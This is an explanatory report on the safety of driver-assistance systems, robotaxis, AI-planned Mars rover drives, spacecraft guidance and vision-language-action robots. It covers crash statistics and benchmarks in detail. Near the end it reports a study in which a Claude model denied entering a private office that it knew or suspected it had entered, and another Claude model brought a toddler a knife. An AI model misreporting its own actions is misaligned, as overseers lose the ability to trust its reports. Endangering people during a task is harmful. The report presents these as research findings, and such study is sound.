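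These reports show that a driver-assistance system was on, but not that it caused the crash. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told deputies a driver-assistance system had been in use. But Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrides Autopilot even when the driver does it by mistake.

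Outsiders can rarely tell the two kinds of crash apart, because Tesla redacts the description of nearly every crash, along with the software version and whether the system was approved for that road. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla files about 85% of the industry's reports, though he accepts that its cars probably also drive the most miles with such systems on.

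### Is FSD several times safer than a human driver?

In November 2025, Tesla reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles of driving with FSD in North America. That is one per 5.1 million miles, against a US average of one per 698,781, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Tesla described this as seven times fewer major collisions, and its executives have since claimed up to ten times fewer. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the company's February 2026 figures for Teslas that people drive themselves. In these figures, "active safety" means features such as automatic emergency braking.

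| Vehicles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| All US vehicles (February 2026) | 660,000 |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety (February 2026) | 855,000 |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety (February 2026) | 2.2 million |
| Teslas with FSD on (November 2025) | 5.1 million |

A manually driven Tesla with active safety travels 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle. FSD multiplies that distance by about 2.3, so more than half of the advertised advantage does not come from FSD.

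Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports that a Reuters investigation found Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with all crashes in the general fleet, including minor ones in which no airbag went off. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla, and so lacks newer safety features. The safety engineer Philip Koopman made a similar criticism of the November figures and, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called Tesla's document "marketing puffery". Tesla acknowledges limits in its method and says some could skew the US average in either direction.

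Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids most of these problems. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, reports major collision rates 40% to 69% lower with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety, depending on the type of road. This claim is more credible, but drivers still choose when to use FSD and may drive themselves in bad weather or confusing traffic.

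The result also reflects the software and an attentive human working together. It can't show how safe the software would be alone, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the drivers prevented. It also doesn't guarantee that the advantage will last. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates that crashes have recently risen faster than miles driven. Part of the rise in crashes per mile could be due to harder driving, since the share of FSD miles away from highways grew from 36% to 42% over the past year.

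### Tesla's cars without a driver

Tesla also runs robotaxis, and in January 2026 it began removing the employees who had ridden in them as safety monitors. On 22 July, its head of AI said that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. By the rule of three, this gives a bound of

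3 ÷ 380,000 ≈ 1 ÷ 127,000.

Tesla could therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that notable incidents happen less than once per 127,000 miles. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have a reported injury crash about once per 265,000 miles. At that rate, ordinary drivers would have about a 24% chance of covering 380,000 miles without such a crash.

Tesla's claim also depends on what "notable" means. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July in the federal reports, so some had happened before the announcement. By the end of September the total was 24, in nearly 2 million miles. Many robotaxi crashes are minor, and the newsletter mentions only one driverless crash that sent someone to hospital. If no other crash caused an injury, the record is better than it looks from the total, because human drivers would have had about seven injury crashes over that distance.

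These cars still sometimes rely on people. A remote employee was driving in five robotaxi crashes, three of them after Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Motorhead found no such case among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and another robotaxi company, Zoox. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports would not include takeovers that went well. Nobody can calculate how often takeovers fail without knowing how many there were in total.

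On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency is auditing how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards. A passenger who sees the car heading for a pedestrian can't steer or brake, so the pedestrian's safety depends on the software, the remote staff and the fallback state.

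### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the street ahead against the signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from reports that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

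| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car predicts that she will clear its lane and keeps accelerating. |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan cross, but the software does not consider a collision between them. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at once would avoid her. |
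| −0.25 | The Cruise car issues its command to brake, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The car stops, with the woman underneath. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software begin a gradual stop. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

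Pulling over was the car's fallback state, meant to get it out of traffic after a collision. According to Exponent's explanation, summarised in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software had the wrong position for the woman, misidentified the part of the car that hit her and misjudged the car's own location. These errors led it to drive on instead of making an emergency stop. A car can pull over safely only if it knows what is beside, in front of and underneath it, so Cruise's fallback relied on the same perception that had just failed. The satellite InnoCube, by contrast, can switch to its idle state without knowing anything about its surroundings.

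A much cruder signal, a spinning wheel, ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion and made the wheel spin, and the software responded by slowing the car to a stop without recognising that anyone was there. If the wheel had not spun, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The human override came too late because the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Remote staff could see and hear what had happened, and Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. His later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that either waiting or having a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging entirely.

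Waiting can also be dangerous. Cruise had already been criticized for stranded cars that blocked streets and emergency crews. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance on were stationary in live traffic lanes. But on a city street with a 25 mph limit, waiting a few seconds after hitting something that might be a person is clearly the smaller risk. A simple guard could enforce this wait, because it would only need to detect an impact, not identify what the car had hit.

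### What happened to Cruise

By the time Cruise met regulators the next day, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. The company did not volunteer this to the regulators, and its first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, the state said, the company had failed to disclose what happened. Cruise then stopped its driverless service and recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

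Koopman thinks the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service was its handling of regulators, more than the crash. He also advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports put Cruise in the best possible light. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both GM and Cruise, and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. The timings come largely from the car's records, so they are probably more reliable than the reports' judgements about what anyone could have foreseen.

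### When a human override counts

A person is a safeguard only if they notice the problem, understand that they must act, have time to act, and have a control that works whatever the model does. All four must hold within the same few seconds. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the person would succeed only about two times in three (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66).

Strengthening one condition can weaken another. An earlier alert gives the driver more time, but a system that alerts on weaker evidence also raises more false alarms, and drivers learn to ignore it. The means of control matters as much as the warning. A driver can press a brake pedal directly, but a remote operator's command has to travel over a wireless link and through the car's computers, any of which may have failed along with the model.

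Developers can measure most of this. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how long its software takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage, and what research it has on drivers' reaction times. An average reaction time would not be enough for a safety case, because a warning timed for the median driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would come too late for half the drivers.

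## A Mars rover route planned by Claude: a general-purpose model checked before it acts

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. The rover covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. A person supervising a car may have only two seconds to correct it, but the rover's engineers can examine a whole route before the rover moves. This lets them use a general-purpose model even though nobody can verify the model itself.

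### From orbital images to wheel tracks

A radio signal took about 20 minutes to reach Mars that month, so nobody could steer the rover from Earth. For 28 years, human planners have instead laid out waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where a rover takes up a new set of instructions. Between waypoints, Perseverance steers itself with software called AutoNav, which builds a 3D map from camera images and avoids obstacles. AutoNav can't plan far ahead, so the waypoints have to keep the rover clear of larger hazards.

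For these drives, Claude chose the waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* recounts that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. They also supplied slope data and images from HiRISE, a camera on a Mars orbiter. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a path from ten-metre segments. It then criticised its own plan and revised the waypoints. This step can remove careless mistakes, but Claude was still working from the same images, so it could not find a hazard they didn't show. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from an earlier Mars mission.

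JPL ran the commands through the simulation it uses every day for Perseverance. The simulation checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the rover's software and to predict the rover's positions and any hazards along the way.

Engineers then reviewed the route and made changes that Anthropic describes as minor. Where the route followed a narrow corridor, ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely.

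An animation in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how AutoNav compared possible paths from moment to moment on Mars. AutoNav could choose only paths inside "keep-in zones", which appear as boxes on the route map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*. These zones limit where the rover can go even if the waypoints are bad. The map also shows that human drivers set the first stretch of the second drive, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead, so JPL's statement that AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" is too strong.

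### What two drives can show

The drives show that a general-purpose model can produce a route that JPL's engineers accept with small corrections and that the rover can follow, but they give almost no information about how often it would produce a bad one. Two successes in two trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 78%, by the same calculation as for InnoCube's seven turns. Counting each of the roughly 46 ten-metre segments as a trial would lower the bound to about 6%, but segments of the same route, planned from the same images, are far from independent.

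The most serious failure is getting stuck permanently. In 2009, the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. The distances in JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) add up to about 136 kilometres for NASA's five Mars rovers, and only Spirit was permanently trapped. One case gives only a rough rate. But if the human standard is one permanent trapping per 136 kilometres, then by the rule of three, AI-planned driving would have to cover about 409 kilometres without one to show that it meets that standard. That is about nine times as far as Perseverance has driven.

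JPL could gather evidence faster by having Claude plan drives that the rover has already made and comparing its routes with those of the human planners. But where the routes differed, nobody would know what would have happened on Claude's.

A successful drive also tests the waypoints and AutoNav together. Perseverance has used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90% of its total distance, so AutoNav may compensate for a poorly placed waypoint. The same problem arises with supervised cars, whose record reflects both the software and the driver.

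According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route. That estimate depends on how much work the review continues to take. After a long run of good plans, reviewers may look less closely, as Bainbridge warned about people who monitor automation. But unlike a driver, they have time for a second look.

JPL doesn't appear to have announced any more AI-planned drives. In October 2026, it still described AutoNav as plotting a course between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". There is probably no technical paper on the drives either. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, November 2026), which has a co-author at NASA's Ames Research Center, cites only JPL's press release for them. So outsiders can't tell how many plans Claude produced or how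 many the engineers rejected.

### Why planning asks less of a model than steering

A rover plan has no effect until somebody transmits it, which leaves time to simulate it and have a person review it. A neural network that steers a satellite directly may have to issue a command every second, and each command takes effect immediately.

People can also read the plan. An engineer who doesn't know how the model chose the waypoints can still draw them on a photograph and see whether the route crosses a boulder field. If the route is bad, the engineer can correct it or plan the drive by hand, and the rover loses at most some driving time.

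When routes are checked before the rover drives them, the model only has to be right often enough to save work, provided that the checks catch its serious mistakes. A route straight into a boulder wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but a sensible-looking route over soft sand is much more dangerous because it might pass every check.

### What the checks miss

A simulator tests a route only against the terrain that engineers have given it. If that terrain model comes from the same orbital data as the plan, an error in the data affects both (a common-cause failure), and simulating more variables would not help.

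The rover's own checks have a different weakness. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, a study with several co-authors at JPL, explain that Perseverance's navigation software judges ground mainly by its shape. It can detect a rock or a steep slope, but ground that looks passable may still let the wheels slip. Sand ripples are one such hazard. The rover measures slip as

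slip = (gap between the position the wheels imply and the position the cameras measure) ÷ distance the wheels imply.

If the wheels turn far enough to cover 10 metres in a straight line but the cameras show that the rover moved only 7, the slip is 0.3. Perseverance reached a slip of 0.3 on one sand dune. Chiu and colleagues note that a planetary rover can't be rescued once it can no longer move, so stopping is a good fallback only if the rover stops before it gets stuck.

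Researchers trained a model to predict slip from camera images, using about 500 Martian days of Perseverance's driving. On 35 days kept out of training, it flagged about 70% of the hazardous ground, which included both high-slip ground and protruding rocks, and about 84% of its warnings were correct. Examples of high slip are scarce because the rover has rarely encountered it, and nobody would drive into deep sand to collect more. The researchers also added the model's predictions to the existing navigation software on a test rover on Earth, which steered around boulders on mostly flat ground but was not tested on slippery sand.

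The reviewers of Claude's route noticed the ripples because they had ground-level images that Claude lacked. A check is most useful when it uses separate information like this. But ground-level cameras have a limited range, so towards the end of the 246-metre route the reviewers probably relied on much the same orbital images as Claude.

### The same arrangement in spacecraft research

Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for satellites. *Satellite Intelligence*, a survey of AI on satellites by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes one in which a language model proposes a series of actions, conventional software checks whether they are physically feasible, and flight software or ground operators give final authorisation. Engineers decide in advance which kinds of action need which level of approval, and the model can't lower that level by judging its own command to be safe.

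*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, measured how well the first two steps work in simulations of a spacecraft that inspects another one in orbit. An operator might ask it to approach slowly, circle the target twice and withdraw to 50 metres. A language model translates the request into a structured form and leaves blank whatever the operator did not specify. Planning software fills the blanks from a list of 13 permitted manoeuvres, and an optimiser calculates the flight path. The path must keep a minimum distance of 30 to 50 metres from the target, depending on the scenario. The optimiser also checks that if the spacecraft lost control, it would drift for a full orbit without coming too close.

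The researchers wrote 300 commands from templates, so they knew the correct form for each. They used the first 100 to develop the model's instructions. The next 100 contained new missions in similar wording, and the last 100 used a terse radio style that the developers had held back. The table gives the share of forms that each system filled in exactly right.

| System that reads the command | Development set | New missions | Radio style |
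|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (small model) | 75% | 78% | 70% |
| Ministral3-8B (small model) | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Hand-written rules, no language model | 92% | 92% | 57% |

The hand-written rules beat both small models on familiar wording but failed on many of the radio-style commands. GPT-5.6 Terra handled this distribution shift in language well, with four errors on the 200 commands outside the development set. That result is compatible at 95% confidence with an error rate of up to about 4.5%. Real operators would probably phrase their requests less predictably than templates do.

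The structure around the model mattered as much as the model. When GPT-5.6 Terra had to propose durations and waypoints without the form or the list of manoeuvres, it rarely produced what the operator wanted. On 158 of the 300 commands, it reached its output limit before giving an answer.

Feedback from a checking program also helped. The program returned forms that broke the rules or contradicted the stated manoeuvres to the model, with an explanation. With up to two revisions, Qwen's score on the development set rose from 75% to 88%. Allowing five revisions did not raise it further, because most of the remaining incorrect forms were valid but had the wrong meaning, which the program could not detect.

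Such errors can also pass the physics check. If an operator asks the spacecraft to withdraw ahead of the target but the form specifies a position behind it, the optimiser may find a safe path to the wrong place. In the test of the hand-written rules on radio-style commands, the software completed a flight path for 85% of the commands, but only 60% ended with a path that met the operator's request. The physics check can establish that a manoeuvre is feasible and keeps a safe distance, but someone still has to confirm that it is what the operator wanted.

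*Intent-aligned Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance via Reasoning Models* (Takubo and D'Amico, 2026) describes an earlier system that gives the operator two places to do this. The operator can override either the model's choice of manoeuvres or the waypoints that follow from it. In 500 simulated scenarios, the optimiser found a path 90.2% of the time. In the other cases it produced no valid path to fly, so a failure at this stage wastes planning time but doesn't endanger the spacecraft.

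Authorisation works only if the person understands the plan. Ho and colleagues had a language model explain routes for a simulated lunar rover. A conventional planner chose the routes, and the language model could rerun it under new conditions but not override it. GPT-5.4's answers were faithful to the planner's results 90.9% of the time when it had access to the planner and mission documents, and 26.7% of the time when it didn't. Even with that access, a scientist who relied on one of the unfaithful answers, about one in eleven, could approve a route for the wrong reason. Checking the planner's own figures before approving anything important is safer.

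These safeguards are much harder to apply when a language model controls the spacecraft directly. *GUIDE* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested direct control in a simulator based on the video game Kerbal Space Program, where the model had to approach one spacecraft while avoiding another that guarded it. Models that reason at length were too slow to control the thrusters, so a faster model flew the spacecraft. Between batches of runs, a stronger model studied the results and revised the faster model's written guidance. The new guidance improved the average score in all four scenarios, although in one the gain could have been due to chance. A simple fixed steering rule still scored better on average in two of the four. Because the stronger model reviewed runs only after they ended, it could improve the guidance for later flights but could not stop a bad command before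 the thrusters carried it out.

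## Robots run by vision-language-action models: what happens in new surroundings

Engineers can check a Mars rover's route before it drives, but nobody can review each movement of a towel-folding robot in advance, because the robot has to keep moving. Many new robots choose their movements with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into commands for the robot's joints. Developers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that handles images and text. The base model therefore controls the motors much more directly than Claude did when it planned the rover's drives.

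### How a model of images and text comes to move an arm

A current example is π0.7, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). It is built on a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, from the same family as the model that interpreted pictures on the satellite YAM-9. The developers added a smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", which takes Gemma's internal activity as input and turns it into movements.

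The model receives images from several cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt such as "clean up the kitchen". It returns an action chunk, a short series of commands for the joints or the hand. The robot often carries out only the first part of a chunk before the model takes in new images and produces the next one.

The training data are mainly recordings of robots at work, many of them demonstrations by people operating the robot. Training adjusts the model to increase the average, over all these recordings, of

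log P(recorded movements | recent images, joint positions, prompt).

The model learns to make the movements that followed similar images and prompts in the recordings. If a new scene resembles none of the recorded ones, this way of learning does not ensure that the robot will move sensibly or stop.

Some of π0.7's training recordings show failures and clumsy attempts. A model that simply imitated everything would blend good technique with bad, so the developers label recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies fast, high-quality movements without mistakes. The prompt can also include the next small step, such as opening the fridge door, and a generated picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards.

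Outputting actions in chunks saves computing time, but the robot can't respond to new images until the model runs again. In *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, Huang and Gao (2026) trained a VLA that also predicts how far a simulated rover can safely drive before it needs a new decision. This distance is normally at least 2 metres, which takes the rover 2.5 seconds at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. In that time, an astronaut walking at the simulation's 0.5 metres per second covers 1.25 metres.

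Google DeepMind's latest system, which Parada (2026) introduces in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, uses a separate planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2. The planner handles conversation with people, breaks a job into steps and tracks progress. A VLA called Gemini Robotics 2 carries out the steps and can control a whole humanoid robot, including its legs and fingers.

### Changing the scene

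Developers often test vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. By 2025 the best models succeeded more than 90% of the time, in scenes very similar to those they had trained on. Two studies late that year tested models in altered scenes. One of them, *LIBERO-Plus*, by Fei, Wang and colleagues, varied the camera position, the robot's starting posture, the layout of objects, the lighting, the background, the wording of the instruction and the sensor noise. Modest changes cut success from 95% to below 30% in the worst cases. Success fell especially sharply when the camera position or the starting posture changed.

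Rewording the instruction did little harm because, as further tests showed, the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and scores above 90% fell to zero. Some models still made the grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object.

Both results suggest that the models had memorised a movement for each scene. If a scene always appears with the same task, a model can score well without using the instruction. It can also learn to match positions in the image directly to arm positions, which are then wrong when the camera moves. Turning a camera by 5 degrees shifts the apparent position of an object one metre away by about 9 centimetres, which is enough to make the gripper miss a cup.

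A VLA can fail at a new task even when the scene is familiar. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues wrote three new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and gave them to a VLA called MolmoAct, which completed none of them.

Newer benchmarks are harder to memorise. NVIDIA's RoboLab has 120 simulated tasks and tests models that learned from recordings of real robots, so the simulator is unfamiliar to them. The highest-ranked VLA on its leaderboard succeeded in 590 of 1,200 attempts, or 49%.

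### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, the company Figure published a test of its Helix 2.5 model on humanoid robots in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure had not collected data in these homes or adjusted the model for them.

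Robots running Figure's Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) in unfamiliar homes, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A version with the same hardware and task data, but without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, succeeded in 9%. No single test task made up more than 1.9% of that dataset. Helix 2.5 also matched the success rate that Figure's previous model reached at a single site after training on data from that site.

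Figure ran the test itself, but the evaluation was blind, which makes it harder for a company to favour its own model. The comparison is good evidence that broad pretraining helps a robot work in a new home. The improvement is one of the largest reported on this problem, but the robot still leaves almost half its jobs unfinished, so it needs somebody nearby.

Failures compound over the steps of a job, so ten independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed with probability

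0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

The same formula can be used to estimate the success rate per step from the success rate per task. If each of Figure's tasks took ten steps and the robot got no second tries, a 56% success rate per task means that about 94.4% of steps succeeded, while 9% means about 78.6%. Pretraining would then have cut the failure rate per step from about 21% to under 6%. Finishing 99% of tasks would require cutting it to about 0.1%, a further reduction of more than fiftyfold.

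### Which tasks and bodies are hardest

Success rates also vary greatly between tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists the rates that Google DeepMind published for its new VLA. One trained model controlled all the robots in the table.

| Task | Robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Humanoid, five-fingered hand | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Humanoid, five-fingered hand | 36% |
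| Tie a trash bag | Humanoid, five-fingered hand | 44% |
| Pick up an object from a shelf | Humanoid | 76% |
| Pick up an object from the floor | Humanoid | 46% |
| Insert parts precisely | Two arms with simple grippers | 90% |
| Pick up and place various objects | Two arms with simple grippers | 74% |

Screwing in a bulb involves the same hand and object as unscrewing one, but according to Utomo it is harder because the hand must keep the bulb aligned while turning it. An operating domain for such a robot has to list tasks as well as places, because good results on one task are weak evidence of how the robot will do on another that looks almost identical.

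Changing the robot's body is another kind of distribution shift. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports tests of a smaller VLA on robots it first encountered late in training. With more practice data, its success rate rose from 7% to 53% on one robot and from 24% to 76% on another. The previous version reached only 7% and 33%. Progress between versions has been fast, but the same document lists limited ability on tasks unlike those in training as a known weakness.

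Physical Intelligence reports an unusual success with its π0.7 model, which folded a T-shirt using a robot for which the company had no laundry data. The model did as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with that robot. People also talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task that was not in its training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) calls these results the "first signs" of a model recombining skills to solve new problems.

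### Chatbots at the controls

A general-purpose model can also direct a robot without training in robotics. In Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in 2025, language models directed a robot vacuum through the steps of delivering butter in a household. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The same year, Anthropic's Project Fetch tested how much Claude helps people without robotics expertise program a robot dog. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six.

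In *Claude plays robotics*, the successor to Project Fetch, the models control the robots themselves. Berman and colleagues found that the results depended as much on how the model was connected to the robot as on the model itself. When models had to specify each movement of a simulated arm, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of LIBERO tasks. A simple tool that let models measure the distance to a chosen point in the image raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6% to 32%.

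The models were also too slow to balance a legged robot, which takes about 83 commands a second. They could produce at most one every two and a half seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator while each model worked. When existing software controlled the legs, the models only had to choose a direction and speed. They could then find a marked table but lost track of their position on longer routes.

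In trials on a real robot dog, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small trash can was out of the way because it appeared left of the centre mark on the image. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a reflection of the target table for the table and drove the robot towards a glass door until someone stopped it. No model completed a loop around the office corridors.

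Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November 2026 test in which models control a simulated humanoid through ten household and factory tasks. Each model gets five practice attempts per task and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra solved all ten scenes in three of the tasks, including one that involved fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model walked to its goal without disturbing any packages. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Ten successes in ten attempts are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of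 up to 26%.

General-purpose models may now be overtaking VLAs in some tests. The leader on NVIDIA's RoboLab is an agent built on a language model, which succeeded in 86% of 3,000 attempts, against 49% for the best VLA. The comparison is not quite equal, because the agent apparently also used depth measurements, which that VLA did not have. Still, a developer who wants a reliable robot can no longer assume that the more specialised model is better. But the tasks are simulated, and the agent failed in about one of every seven attempts.

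### Recognising physical danger

A robot can carry out every movement correctly and still hurt someone, for example by handing a hot drink to a child. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise such dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, which was built from real scenes and hospital injury reports and has about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The second version, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues), added videos of risky situations and tests of physical limits, such as a box too heavy to lift.

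The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 and concerns a planner in charge of a VLA. According to Google DeepMind, the planner has to refuse tasks that break its operating rules and trigger a stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close. It also has to avoid giving the VLA tasks it probably can't do, and ask a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. These duties resemble those of a guard, but a learned model performs them.

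Utomo also quotes scores from two related tests. One measures how often a model follows stated safety rules, and the other measures how well it judges whether a person is within one metre.

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Judges human proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
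| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

The improvement over three months is very large. It also means that in April, Google DeepMind's specialised robotics model followed safety instructions about half as often as general-purpose models.

Recognising a danger in a test question is easier than noticing it while doing another task. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

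Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute the difference largely to models' failure to understand their surroundings. A model can't apply a rule about toddlers and knives if it doesn't recognise the toddler or the knife. But misperception doesn't explain every failure. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though, according to the researchers, it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figures are not estimates of how often such things would happen in a home. They are still strong evidence that a model with a good safety record in text won't necessarily be safe when it controls a robot.

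Unclear instructions cause similar trouble. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that agents built to answer questions about the rooms they explore failed to recognise when a question was ambiguous or incomplete. Larger models, more reasoning and extra training brought only superficial gains, because the agents relied on the wording of the question instead of what the cameras showed.

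### What the robot inherits from its base model

A company that builds a VLA hopes to keep the base model's knowledge of objects and words. Further training can erode that knowledge, because learning to produce movements changes the same parameters that store it. π0.7's developers use a method called "knowledge insulation" to limit the damage. The action expert can read the internal activity of the base model, Gemma, but errors in the action expert's movements don't change Gemma's parameters. Gemma still trains on robot data, but on the more stable task of predicting movements written as a series of symbols.

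Some knowledge does seem to survive. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. Huang and Gao built a lunar rover on the vision-language model Qwen3.5-4B and trained it on only about 53 hours of simulated driving with clean images. It performed about as well as a conventional navigation system when the researchers disturbed its camera images in ways absent from training. Neither result alone shows how much the base model contributed and how much the robot data did. The LIBERO tests also show that a VLA can fail to use what the base model learned about language, even if the network still contains that knowledge.

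A vision-language-action model has no obvious way to refuse a request. It outputs numbers for the joints, and it is trained on recordings of robots doing what they were asked. In its document on the On-Device model, Google DeepMind notes that a model restricted to physical actions can't write harmful text, and recommends pairing it with a planner that judges whether a request is safe. In such a system, any refusal behavior the robot keeps from the base model has to come through the planner.

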